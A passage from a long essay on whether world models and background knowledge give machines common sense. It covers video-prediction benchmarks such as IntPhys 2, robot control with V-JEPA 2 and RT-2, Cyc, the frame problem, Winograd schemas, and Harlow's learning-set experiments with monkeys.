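| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
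|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The figures are rough. The success rate for placing a cup is higher than for grasping it, by three trials in twenty, even though placing requires grasping first. (The two tasks also used different goal photographs.) The gap was wider in the comparison with Cosmos, which was run in one laboratory. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per movement rather than 16 seconds, and the robot never picked up and placed either object. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, so the amount of video alone does not determine how well a model controls a robot. However, Cosmos could consider only 80 candidates a round, and Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first reported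 attempt to control a robot with it.

These results are the best support from robotics for LeCun's first claim. A model trained mostly on video needed only a little training on actions to handle objects in a new room. But Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in its data, its architecture and how it chooses movements, so the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage came from the million hours of video.

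The system also had a lot of help. To pick up and place an object, it needed three goal photographs in sequence: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The model also has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the arm, often without the arm's base in view, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Its predictions get worse the further ahead they go, since each one builds on the last. Assran and colleagues name picking and placing without the intermediate photographs as one of the tasks it cannot do for this reason.

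### Measuring surprise

A robot can grasp a cup without having any expectation about cups that pass behind a screen. To test for such expectations, researchers borrow the violation-of-expectation method from infant psychology. They run a model on a possible video and a matched impossible one, let it predict a short way ahead throughout each, and record its errors. The surprise score is

S = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

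If the errors are 0.42 and 0.40, the score is +0.02 and the model gets the pair right. If they are reversed, it gets the pair wrong. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test needs no labels or extra training because the model already makes predictions. But "surprise" overstates what the error measures, since anything hard to predict raises it, whether or not it breaks a law of physics.

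PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, was an early success. It learned how objects behave from videos of simple scenes, and its prediction error rose when objects vanished or passed through one another. But the researchers supplied an outline of each object, so PLATO did not have to discover objects itself, and the result depended on the model treating the scene as a set of separate things. Because the concept of an object was built in, PLATO fits Spelke's account of infants at least as well as LeCun's.

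In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested a model without that help. The model, V-JEPA, is the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. It had no built-in notion of an object and learned by filling in gaps in ordinary videos. On three sets of test videos, its prediction errors were significantly larger for physically impossible events than for possible ones. On one of these sets, IntPhys, a V-JEPA model correctly identified the impossible video in 98.3% of pairs. Garrido and colleagues argue that these results challenge the idea that a system needs hardwired core knowledge to understand everyday physics.

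That was a strong result for machines. It showed that watching can be enough to produce the right expectations, at least in scenes like those in IntPhys. It cannot show that infants acquire these expectations the same way, and newborn chicks plainly do not. The scenes were also very simple, and on another of the three sets the models did well on one task but close to chance on others.

### IntPhys 2

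In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with a video-game engine. It has realistic rooms and landscapes, moving shadows, and cameras that sometimes turn away and back. Every scene temporarily hides something from view, often for longer than in earlier tests. The scenes cover four principles: objects persist (permanence), keep their shape (immutability), move along unbroken paths (continuity) and do not pass through each other (solidity).

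Each scene comes as a set of four videos. In the first, a silver ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and bounces off. In the second, it rolls straight through the brick, which is impossible. The other two show the same motions without the brick, so the straight roll is possible and the sudden change of direction is impossible. A model that always finds straight rolls easier to predict will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, and score 50%. The original IntPhys used the same arrangement.

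| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language and video) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the old test fell almost to chance on the new one. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on far more video, did worse than V-JEPA on the old test and slightly better on the new one. Its 57.5% on the new test is 291 of 506 pairs. Guessing would average 253 and rarely exceed 275, so the result is probably better than chance. But Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, which inflates the scores. On a held-out set, which they ran only once, V-JEPA 2 got 56.4%, a score that guessing would reach about one time in twenty. People also had a harder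 task, because they judged each video by itself, while the predictive models only had to pick the worse video in each pair. When those models had to classify single videos, they did no better than chance.

The scores are strong evidence against the idea that V-JEPA had acquired a general understanding of solid objects from watching video. What it had learned worked in bare scenes but failed in furnished ones. Poor memory may explain part of this failure, and Bordes and colleagues name it as a notable candidate. In most cases the models took in 16 to 32 frames at a time, and a model that has lost track of a hidden ball cannot detect that the ball is missing, whatever it has learned about balls. Camera movement explains little, since the models also scored close to chance when the camera was still.

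### More video, or a child's video

Neither more video nor video closer to what children see appears to close the gap. Su and colleagues' model scored 50% on IntPhys 2 after training on 472 hours of children's head-camera footage. In the same study, a model trained on just 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. The scores do not follow the amount of video, and the differences are too small to mean much. Bordes and colleagues had obtained 57.5% with V-JEPA 2, so the details of the testing procedure apparently made more difference than the choice of training video.

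This counts against the hope that more internet video would be enough for models of this design. Every model scored near the floor, however, so the test can't show which video is best. The footage also misses anything the children may have seen earlier that taught them about hidden objects. Infants pass the rotating-screen test at five months, and the three children wore their cameras from 6 to 32 months of age, for about two hours a week.

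The children's footage did produce one suggestive difference. When Su and colleagues plotted the errors frame by frame, those of the two models with little training followed events in the video more closely than V-JEPA 2's did. But for all the models, the curves for possible and impossible videos had nearly the same shape, so the difference in average error over a whole clip could easily go either way by chance.

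### Where the error comes from

A correct score would be more convincing if the error rose where and when the ball went through the brick. Xu and Cai (2026) checked this in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* by marking the frames and patches in which each violation became visible, then computing the surprise score over the whole predicted scene and over the marked region alone. In one pair, the whole-scene score was −0.017, a miss, while the local score was +0.069, a hit. In another, the whole-scene score was barely positive, a hit, but the local score was negative, so the model had got that pair right because of something elsewhere in the picture.

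They then counted how often this happened, using 150 pairs from the videos made for PLATO and a V-JEPA early in its training (step 10,000 of 83,250) on footage from young children's head cameras. Both scores were right on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. They disagreed on the other 43 (28.7%), with only the local score right on 24 and only the whole-scene score right on 19. By the end of training, the scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had also agreed on about 89% before training, when the weights were random. Final accuracy was still near 50%, so much of the agreement came from both scores being wrong on the same pairs.

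Xu and Cai's results weaken the evidence both for and against the models. Models get some pairs right by luck, and fail others because averaging over the scene dilutes a correct local response. When only the marked region counted, accuracy on continuity dropped from about 80% to 54% for the children's-footage model of Su and colleagues, but rose from about 68% to 73% for V-JEPA. The local score can also be wrong. In one IntPhys example, three of four models had larger errors on the *possible* video in the region where the violation occurred in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this is because the possible video had a moving object there, which is harder to predict than the empty floor in the other video. IntPhys 2 came without markings for violations, a gap that *PhysTrace* (2026) also fills by labelling when each one occurs.

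### Newer scores on IntPhys 2

A model might contain information about what is possible even if its prediction errors don't reflect it. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's representations of videos labelled "possible" or "impossible". *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that on the original IntPhys, probes begin to detect the distinction about a third of the way through the encoder, detect it best in the middle, and detect it less well towards the output. A surprise score uses representations from near the output, so it may miss some of what the model has learned.

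On IntPhys 2, though, probes do little better than the surprise score. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of about 58% for V-JEPA 2. A probe on the same representations identified which of four visual styles a clip had about 98% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested three diffusion models and several encoders with the same procedure, and all scored between roughly 55% and 68%. Generators were marginally ahead on solidity and encoders on immutability. On this evidence, neither JEPAs nor generators have a clear advantage, and neither way of predicting video has produced a firm grasp of hidden objects in realistic scenes.

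*GEOPHYS* (2026) reports 93.3%, almost the human level, by combining several models. The study uses both majority votes and an "or" rule, which counts a pair as solved if any one model gets it right. Under the "or" rule, four models guessing at random would solve 1 − (½)⁴ of the pairs, or 94%, so the 93.3% is no evidence that any single model understands the scenes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a scene only if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones, which guessing achieves one time in six. Because the scoring rules differ, scores from these studies cannot be compared directly.

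Large multimodal models, which take in language as well as pictures, have no surprise score, so Bordes and colleagues asked them whether each video was plausible and reported each model's best result across several prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 55.6% overall and 64% on the easiest scenes, and GPT-4o scored 53.8%. Rewording the question changed the scores considerably, and most models did worse when they received more frames. On *WorldBench* (2026), a different test with questions about motion and support, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.7%, which the paper describes as only slightly better than chance. *PhysMRV* (2026) concludes from several such tests that being good at recognizing what is in a video does not reliably make a model good at judging whether the events could happen. The Gemini models date from 2025 and GPT-4o is older, so these scores are a poor guide to the multimodal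 models of late 2026.

### What a camera cannot record

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that the models' failures come partly from the limits of video, in addition to any faults in memory or training that engineers can hope to fix. Two situations can look the same but turn out differently because of something a camera doesn't record, such as weight or friction. In their simulations, a ball rolls into a tower of blocks that may be wood or steel, and a robot pours a liquid that may flow like water or like honey. Video generators produced smooth, believable clips that broke the rules of contact and flow, and a planner based on predicted representations chose movements that looked sensible but could not work. They say that more footage of the same kind would not help, because it fits both possibilities equally well.

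The argument holds for a single image, since a picture of a snowy road can't show whether the tyres will grip. It is weaker for a lifetime of watching, because people often watch others act. Someone who has seen a dozen cars brake on snow has seen the effects of friction without ever driving. Thorpe and colleagues accept that a learner can sometimes infer hidden properties if it has strong prior assumptions or varied enough interventions to learn from. Watching might then teach a driver that snow is slippery, but he would still have to brake gently to find out how much grip this particular road has.

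LeWorldModel learns from actions from the start, since its training data pair every frame with what the agent did. Maes and colleagues measured how much its prediction error rose after unexpected events in three simple simulated worlds. The error rose sharply in all three when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. They conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. But objects do not change colour for no reason either, and Garrido and colleagues list such changes among the things people expect not to happen. Maes and colleagues also trained the model separately on each world, so the test does not show that what it learned would carry over to an unfamiliar one.

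A JEPA's freedom to ignore detail can lead it to leave out the objects it needs for planning. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in LeWorldModel, which succeeds 98% of the time at pushing one large block into place. After training on scenes with several small objects, the model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. The pusher rarely hit anything in these scenes, so the agent's actions changed very little of the picture, and the encoder could leave out both the pusher and the objects with hardly any effect on its prediction error. Doubling the objects' radius made no difference, but the same model could plan when more of the picture responded to the agent's actions. The bell-curve penalty did not prevent the failure, because it requires the representations to vary without specifying what they should vary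 with.

Strohm and colleagues addressed the problem by training the model to represent the results of its own actions. They added a third term to the loss, which requires that the agent's action can be worked out from the representations before and after it. Success rose to 35%. The agent now succeeded in nearly all the trials that only required moving the pusher and in 16% of the harder pushes, but in none of the hardest. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the video, the gain disappeared. As with the kittens in the gondola, seeing the scene change was of little use until the learner could connect the changes with its own movements.

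LeCun has since founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a company that develops world models. Zidan and colleagues cite it as a sign of growing investment in the field. AMI Labs does not appear to have published a trained model, or a score on any of these tests, under its own name. LeCun is an author of LeWorldModel, but the affiliations listed on the paper are Mila and the Université de Montréal, New York University, Samsung and Brown University. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check whether the company's systems do better than V-JEPA 2 on tests such as the one in which a ball rolls through a brick.

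## Background knowledge from written rules and from language

A model trained on video has to learn from its data that a ball cannot roll through a brick. A programmer could instead write that fact down, or a machine might learn it from the large amount of text people have written. If either method worked well enough, learning from video would be only one of several ways to give a machine common sense, however infants acquire theirs.

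### McCarthy's trip to the airport

McCarthy's 1959 paper on the advice taker works through one example. The user is at his desk and wants to be at the airport. The program's premises, slightly simplified, are:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- Whatever is at a place is also at any larger place that contains it.
- One can walk between any two points at home, and drive a car between any two points in the county.

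The program infers that the user and the car are both at home, so he can walk to the car. The car and the airport are both in the county, so he can then drive to the airport. Walking and then driving would achieve the goal, so the program concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)).

McCarthy deliberately left out the premise that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with 1,000 known places has 499,500 pairs, and nobody memorizes a sentence about each pair. One general rule covers them all, which is the main appeal of giving a machine knowledge as written rules.

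Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked in *Discussion of the Paper*, the exchange printed with McCarthy's article. He said that a taxi might be cheaper and that the right choice depends on when the flight leaves, which is not among the premises. But his main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would still have to pick out the few that matter to the problem. He doubted that any program could do this. McCarthy replied that he meant the example for thinking about kinds of reasoning, and that the conceptual difficulties arose even at this small scale. He expected that making the model more complex would be easy once researchers had solved these difficulties.

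### What Cyc contains

The largest test of that expectation was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of facts his team entered by hand: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Such facts rarely appear in print, even in children's encyclopedias, because stating them to another person would be confusing or insulting.

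An entry in Cyc's formal language looks like this:

(relationAllExists biologicalMother ChordataPhylum FemaleAnimal)

It means that every chordate (an animal in the group that includes all vertebrates) has a mother, which is a female animal. If Cyc also contains the facts that Fido is a dog and that dogs are chordates, it can infer that Fido has a mother, although nobody entered anything about her.

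Lenat described a prototype that used such knowledge to find mistakes in databases, for example employees recorded as hired before they were born. Suppose a table lists Ann as born in 1970 and hired in 1962. A company can hire only people who exist, and people do not exist before they are born, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. An ordinary database program would accept both dates because each is valid by itself.

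Most everyday facts have exceptions. For example, one can see a person's heart during heart surgery, and one cannot see a person's nose in total darkness. Cyc therefore treats nearly every entry as true by default and files it under one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light. Lenat's team first gave each entry a numerical certainty, but the system became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced the numbers with statements that one entry is more likely than another. When entries conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

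### Where Cyc stalled

By 1995, after a person-century of work, Cyc had about a million hand-written entries on 100,000 concepts. Lenat had always planned for it to learn the rest by reading, starting around the mid-1990s. He thought that a machine learns "at the fringe of what one already knows", so a million entries should be enough for it to start. LeCun similarly claims that background knowledge shortens learning, but he proposes a different source for that knowledge.

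People wrote rules for Cyc by hand for decades. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was secretive, so outsiders had little chance to look for such evidence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may also explain why few other researchers took up Lenat's approach. Cyc did have practical uses. For example, the Cleveland Clinic used it to let researchers query records of heart and chest surgery in ordinary English.

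Speed was a persistent problem. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that a formal language that can express anything English can makes inference much too slow. A simpler language is faster, but it may not distinguish "every Swede has a king" (the same one) from "every Swede has a mother" (usually a different one). Lenat's team kept the expressive language and gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its entries. They also wrote special-purpose shortcuts, more than 1,100 by 2019 according to Brachman and Levesque. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc can now reason in real time.

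Brachman and Levesque make a more basic criticism by comparing systems like Cyc to a calculator, since a person chooses the question, presses a button and decides what to do with the answer. Cyc has no goals or history of its own, so it never has to detect that something has gone wrong. By their definition, it has never shown common sense, although it contains a great deal of commonsense knowledge.

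### The robot and the bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett had described what might happen if such a system did have to act. He imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, and does so. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out too.

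Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

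All three robots have the facts they need, and R1D1 and R2D1 can also reason correctly. They fail because they cannot find the one relevant implication in time. Dennett calls this the frame problem, although McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term in 1969 for a narrower problem, which is that a logical description of the world needs statements about what each action leaves unchanged. A robot with 20 possible actions and 500 facts to track could need 10,000 such statements, nearly all as trivial as the one about the walls.

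In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) held that default reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. One rule, that a fact stays true unless something is known to change it, replaces the 10,000 statements. But this rule would not have saved R1. Before the robot pulls the wagon, the bomb is on the wagon and in the room. By default both facts should stay true, but they can't both be true once the wagon has left the room. The robot also needs to know that things on a wagon move with it, and to apply that knowledge to the bomb rather than to the dust on the wagon's floor.

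LeCun's kind of world model avoids part of this difficulty. A model that predicts the whole next scene moves the wagon and everything on it in one step, without having to prove anything about the walls. The robot only has to check whether the predicted scene contains a bomb next to it. This only works if the model represents the bomb, and LeWorldModel's failure with small objects shows that a learned representation can leave out what matters. The encoder learns what to keep during training, so relevance is determined then rather than during the emergency.

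### Common sense as skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the problem was more fundamental than speed. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts about objects and their uses would be enough for common sense. Dreyfus replied that the difficulty was knowing which facts are relevant in a given situation, not storing them. A programmer could add rules about relevance, but those rules would apply only in some situations, so the machine would need further rules for when to use them. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour at all.

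On Dreyfus's account, a learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver no longer does. Years of practice have changed how she sees the road, so she notices when she is approaching a bend too fast and lifts her foot off the accelerator without consulting a rule. If common sense is like this, writing down more facts will never produce it.

Dennett's paper contains a good reply to Dreyfus, although Dennett did not direct it at him. He describes making himself a midnight snack of turkey, bread and beer, a routine that takes no conscious thought. If someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive, he would have acted differently, even with no practice in handling explosive beer. Dennett argues that since a single sentence can change the routine, the information in that sentence must somehow be available to whatever controls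 his behaviour. Similarly, an experienced driver who hears on the radio that a bridge ahead has collapsed will turn round without needing any practice with collapsed bridges.

This shows that a person can use facts, but not that the facts are stored as anything like sentences. Dennett himself thought it preposterous to store them as a long list of sentences. Brachman and Levesque agree that no number of stored facts adds up to common sense, but they expect the knowledge in projects like Cyc to be valuable once it is part of an agent that can decide when to use it. They also want autonomous systems to be able to take advice, which a skill gained only through practice does not allow. Dreyfus is more persuasive about the bend than about the bridge. Common sense seems to need both a practised ability to notice what matters and the ability to act on a fact one has just heard.

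### Everyday facts from predicting text

Language models get their knowledge from sentences, but nobody chooses the facts or writes them as rules. During training, a model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word). Its penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty.

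Lenat gives the example of Mary, who pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Suppose the story continues, "She drank it at once and burned her tongue." A model that gives "tongue" a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits on that word, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives it 1/2. The story never mentions that the water is hot, but a model that represents it as hot will predict "tongue" better, along with "steam", "carefully" and "blew on it" in thousands of other stories. Writers leave out what everyone knows, but that knowledge affects what they do write, so a model can learn about it from the text.

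A model could also lower its penalty without representing heat, by learning that "kettle" and "burned" often occur close together. A model that does represent heat would make the same prediction here, so researchers needed a test to distinguish the two.

### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in 1972. The sentences about the falling rock and the bottle form a Winograd schema, since changing a word reverses what the pronoun refers to. Lenat's 1995 article has another good example:

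- The police arrested the demonstrators because they *feared* violence.
- The police arrested the demonstrators because they *advocated* violence.

People see at once that "they" are the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar cannot show whom "they" refers to. Levesque also required that simple word associations not reveal the answer. Someone who always picks the police gets one of the two sentences right and scores 50%. Lenat thought that statistics and word frequencies "do not resolve such questions", and that a machine first needed to know a few things about police and demonstrators.

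In the only formal competition, in 2016, the best program got 58% right on a related set of pronoun questions. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used language models to calculate which version was more probable, "because the police feared violence" or "because the demonstrators feared violence". This simple method got about 64% right on the standard set of 273 questions. GPT-2, a larger model from OpenAI, reached about 71% in 2019. Later that year, another model, RoBERTa, reached 90%, close to the human score, after extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar questions.

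Lenat's prediction had failed, at least as he stated it. Statistics did resolve the pronouns, given enough text and a large enough network. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, concluded that resolving pronouns had been a poor stand-in for common sense. Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had reason to value the test, since they had helped Levesque design it. The same models still made elementary mistakes on other everyday questions.

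Other research gave more specific reasons for doubt. Some schemas contained associations that their writers had missed, and many had been on the web long enough to end up in training data. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Under a strict version of this rule, popular models without extra training did no better than chance. The researchers inferred that most of the progress came from training on thousands of similar questions. Such training teaches a model about the test as well as about the world, and it uses far more examples than the few-trial learning that LeCun wants to explain.

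### Everyday reasoning in newer models

Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer about whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they were not round. Such examples go out of date quickly and are a poor measure of how often a model is wrong, because people publish the most striking ones.

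*Global PIQA* (2025), by Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and colleagues, is a more systematic test. Each question describes a practical goal and offers two methods, only one of which would work. A group of 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote the questions by hand in 116 language varieties. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little written text. Guessing would score 50%, so 37 points is most of the range between guessing and a perfect score.

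If a model had learned from English how knots, glue and boiling water behave, it ought to be able to use that knowledge in any language it can read. The gap suggests that some of its everyday knowledge is tied to the language it was learned in. But the gap may also exist because the models misread some of the questions, or because more than half the questions in the untranslated part of the test mention local foods, customs or traditions. A person from another country might get those wrong too. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

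### What text leaves out

Many researchers argue that no amount of text could supply physical common sense. Shanahan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that text-only models lack grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for, and that this is arguably an "insuperable barrier" to such models ever fully matching people. They were referring to GPT-3, which struggled with inferences that people find easy.

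The argument's three parts are not equally convincing. One is that writers omit the obvious, which is true, but the story of Mary's kettle shows how a model can recover some of what they omit. Another is that a text-only model connects words only with other words, so it links "slippery" to "ice" and "fall" but never to a loss of grip. Yet people who are blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from conversation, so a learner can gain useful knowledge of a property it has never sensed. The people who wrote the text also had bodies, and their descriptions reflect the world they lived in.

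Some physical knowledge consists of quantities and timing that people rarely put into words and often could not. Recipe writers tell cooks to crack an egg gently, but they don't give the force in newtons or explain how to adjust it as the shell gives way. On this view, a model trained on text could learn that eggs are fragile and still break them when picking them up.

### Robots that start from web data

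Robots that run on vision-language models provide an imperfect test of this argument. These models learn from images as well as text from the web, but their web data contain no record of a robot's own movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, used such a model to control a robot arm. The engineers wrote each movement as a short string of numbers so that the model could produce movements the way it produces words. They then trained the model further on recordings of people controlling robots.

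RT-2 succeeded in about 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were absent from the robot recordings. RT-1, an earlier system that used the same kind of recordings without this web training, succeeded in 32%. Versions of one 5-billion-parameter model averaged 42% to 44% in unfamiliar conditions with web training and 9% without it. This second comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of web training, since a network of that size learns poorly from robot recordings alone, and the much smaller RT-1 did better. The gap between 32% and 62% is a fairer estimate, though RT-1 and RT-2 also differ in size and design.

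RT-2 could pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for an extinct animal, although no robot recording had taught it the phrase. But its developers reported that web training gave the robot no new motions. It could use a movement on a new object or for a new purpose only if the recordings already contained that kind of movement. This is roughly what the argument about eggs predicts. RT-2 learned what things are and what people want done with them from the web, but it learned how to move from the robot recordings.

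A 2025 study by the company Physical Intelligence tested a similar system, π0.5, in three homes that its robots had never entered. The company had trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 other homes, along with data from other kinds of robots and from the web. The robot could often complete tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed, though it still made mistakes. Leaving out the web data did not reduce performance on household tasks of this kind by a statistically significant amount. Leaving out the data from other robots reduced it much more. Web data mattered most when someone asked the robot to pick up a kind of object that did not appear in its robot recordings.

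However, even the version of π0.5 without web data began as a vision-language model that had already learned from the web. The researchers removed web examples only from the later training. Their comparison therefore shows how much additional web data helped a robot that already had plenty of background knowledge, but gives little evidence about how a robot with none would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

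## How background knowledge reduces the number of trials

LeCun claims that background knowledge shortens learning, which could be true whether the knowledge comes from evolution, video or text. A short calculation shows how many trials this knowledge could save an agent, and when it would lead the agent to waste trials.

### Counting trials

Suppose a new task follows one of 1,024 possible rules. Suppose also that a learner can always find a trial whose result eliminates half of the weight it still has spread over them. Such a trial provides one bit of information. The true rule's share of the remaining weight doubles each time, so if it starts with a prior weight of p, its share reaches 1 after about

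n = −log₂ p

trials. A learner with no background knowledge gives every rule a weight of 1/1,024 and needs 10 trials.

Now suppose that background knowledge puts 90% of the weight on 8 of the rules and spreads the rest over the other 1,016. Each favoured rule has a weight of 0.9/8, or about 0.11, so the learner needs about 3 trials if one of them is true. Each of the others has a weight of about 0.0001, so the learner needs about 13 trials if one of those is true. That is more than it would need with no background knowledge, because it uses its early trials on the eight favoured rules.

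If the true rule is among the eight rules 90% of the time, as the learner assumes, the learner needs about 4 trials on average. It still needs fewer trials than the ignorant learner as long as the true rule is among the eight more than about a third of the time, so background knowledge can be quite unreliable and still help. But a learner that gives the true rule a weight of zero will never find it. The chicks that still expected objects to stay put after watching thousands of them teleport seem to have started with a weight close to zero on teleporting.

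Most real trials yield much less than one bit of information. If a random attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, it provides about 0.011 bits on average, so the learner needs nearly 90 attempts to gain one bit. Knowledge therefore also helps by suggesting what to try. Someone who sees a key and a locked door will try the key in the door long before random movements would bring them together.

The calculation concerns only how a learner distributes weight across the possibilities. Good habits could distribute it as well as an understanding of causes could, so the learner does not need a world model.

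### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported that monkeys can become better at learning. He showed a monkey two different-looking objects, one covering a small well with food in it and the other covering an empty well. On each trial, the monkey moved one object and kept any food it found. The food was under the same object on every trial, whichever side that object was on. After a fixed number of trials, Harlow replaced both objects and began a new problem.

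The monkey can only guess on the first trial of each problem, but the result gives it enough information to choose correctly from then on. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972), a review of two decades of this research, reports that Harlow gave his monkeys 344 problems. They chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time in the first 8 problems, barely better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time in the last 112.

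The calculation predicts this. If a monkey considers only two rules, that the food is always under this object or always under that one, each has a weight of ½ and a single trial shows which is correct. An inexperienced monkey considers other possibilities too. Harlow found that his monkeys kept returning to an object they liked, favoured one side, confused the object with the side it was on, and tried the other object even after finding food. Most of these errors became less common with training.

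Since the objects were new each time, the monkeys must have learned how Harlow's puzzles worked. They learned this by acting and getting food. The experiment is good evidence that earlier knowledge shortens learning, but it doesn't support the idea that such knowledge comes mostly from observation. The monkeys also had to work through hundreds of problems to save a few trials on each later one.

Repetition alone did not prepare monkeys for new problems. Medin describes an experiment in which monkeys had 2,000 trials on only six problems, and then did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no training. In another, monkeys trained on ten new problems each day did better on unfamiliar problems afterwards than monkeys whose ten daily problems included seven repeats. However, five monkeys that practised on every pairing of just four objects, with the correct choice often reversed, immediately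 did very well on new objects. Varying which object was correct may have mattered more than varying the objects themselves.

### An associative account of fast learning

Harlow's result suggests that the monkeys grasped an abstract rule: stay with an object that had food under it, and switch if it did not. Psychologists have long tried to explain the result more simply through associative learning, which forms and strengthens links between things that occur together, such as an object and food. In the crudest version, food strengthens whatever choice came just before it.

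Researchers taught monkeys to abandon an object that had just produced food and choose the other one, and most monkeys learned this more easily than staying with the first. A marble on the first trial also signaled which object to choose at least as well as food did. Monkeys evidently use a reward as information about what to do next, rather than simply repeating the choice that produced it.

Medin proposed a better version. On each trial the monkey looks over four cues (each object, the left side and the right side), recalls how much food similar cues have led to, and picks the most promising. After many problems, objects in general have a good record of leading to food, while sides do not. The monkey therefore expects food from both objects in a new pair, because they resemble the old ones, and ignores the sides. One trial then makes one object slightly more promising than the other, which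 is enough to determine the monkey's choice. Medin suggested that the monkeys had learned what to expect rather than how to learn.

Several results favour Medin's account. A computer simulation of it produced learning curves and error patterns like those of real monkeys. Early in training, both the simulation and the monkeys learned more from a correct first choice than from a wrong one, but later they learned more from a wrong one. A monkey that simply applied Harlow's rule should do equally well after either. It should also be able to use the rule immediately in a task where the correct object changes partway through a problem, but monkeys that had mastered the ordinary problems were only somewhat better at this. Chimpanzees that had practised such reversals did well on ordinary problems immediately, so Medin's account may fit monkeys better than apes. His model had not been fully tested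 when he wrote.

In all the accounts, experience with earlier problems makes later learning faster. In Medin's model, the expectations carried over from old objects play the same role as the prior weights in the calculation. The accounts differ on whether the animal also predicts the results of its actions. Researchers can settle this by changing what an outcome is worth to the animal, but not by measuring how fast it learns.

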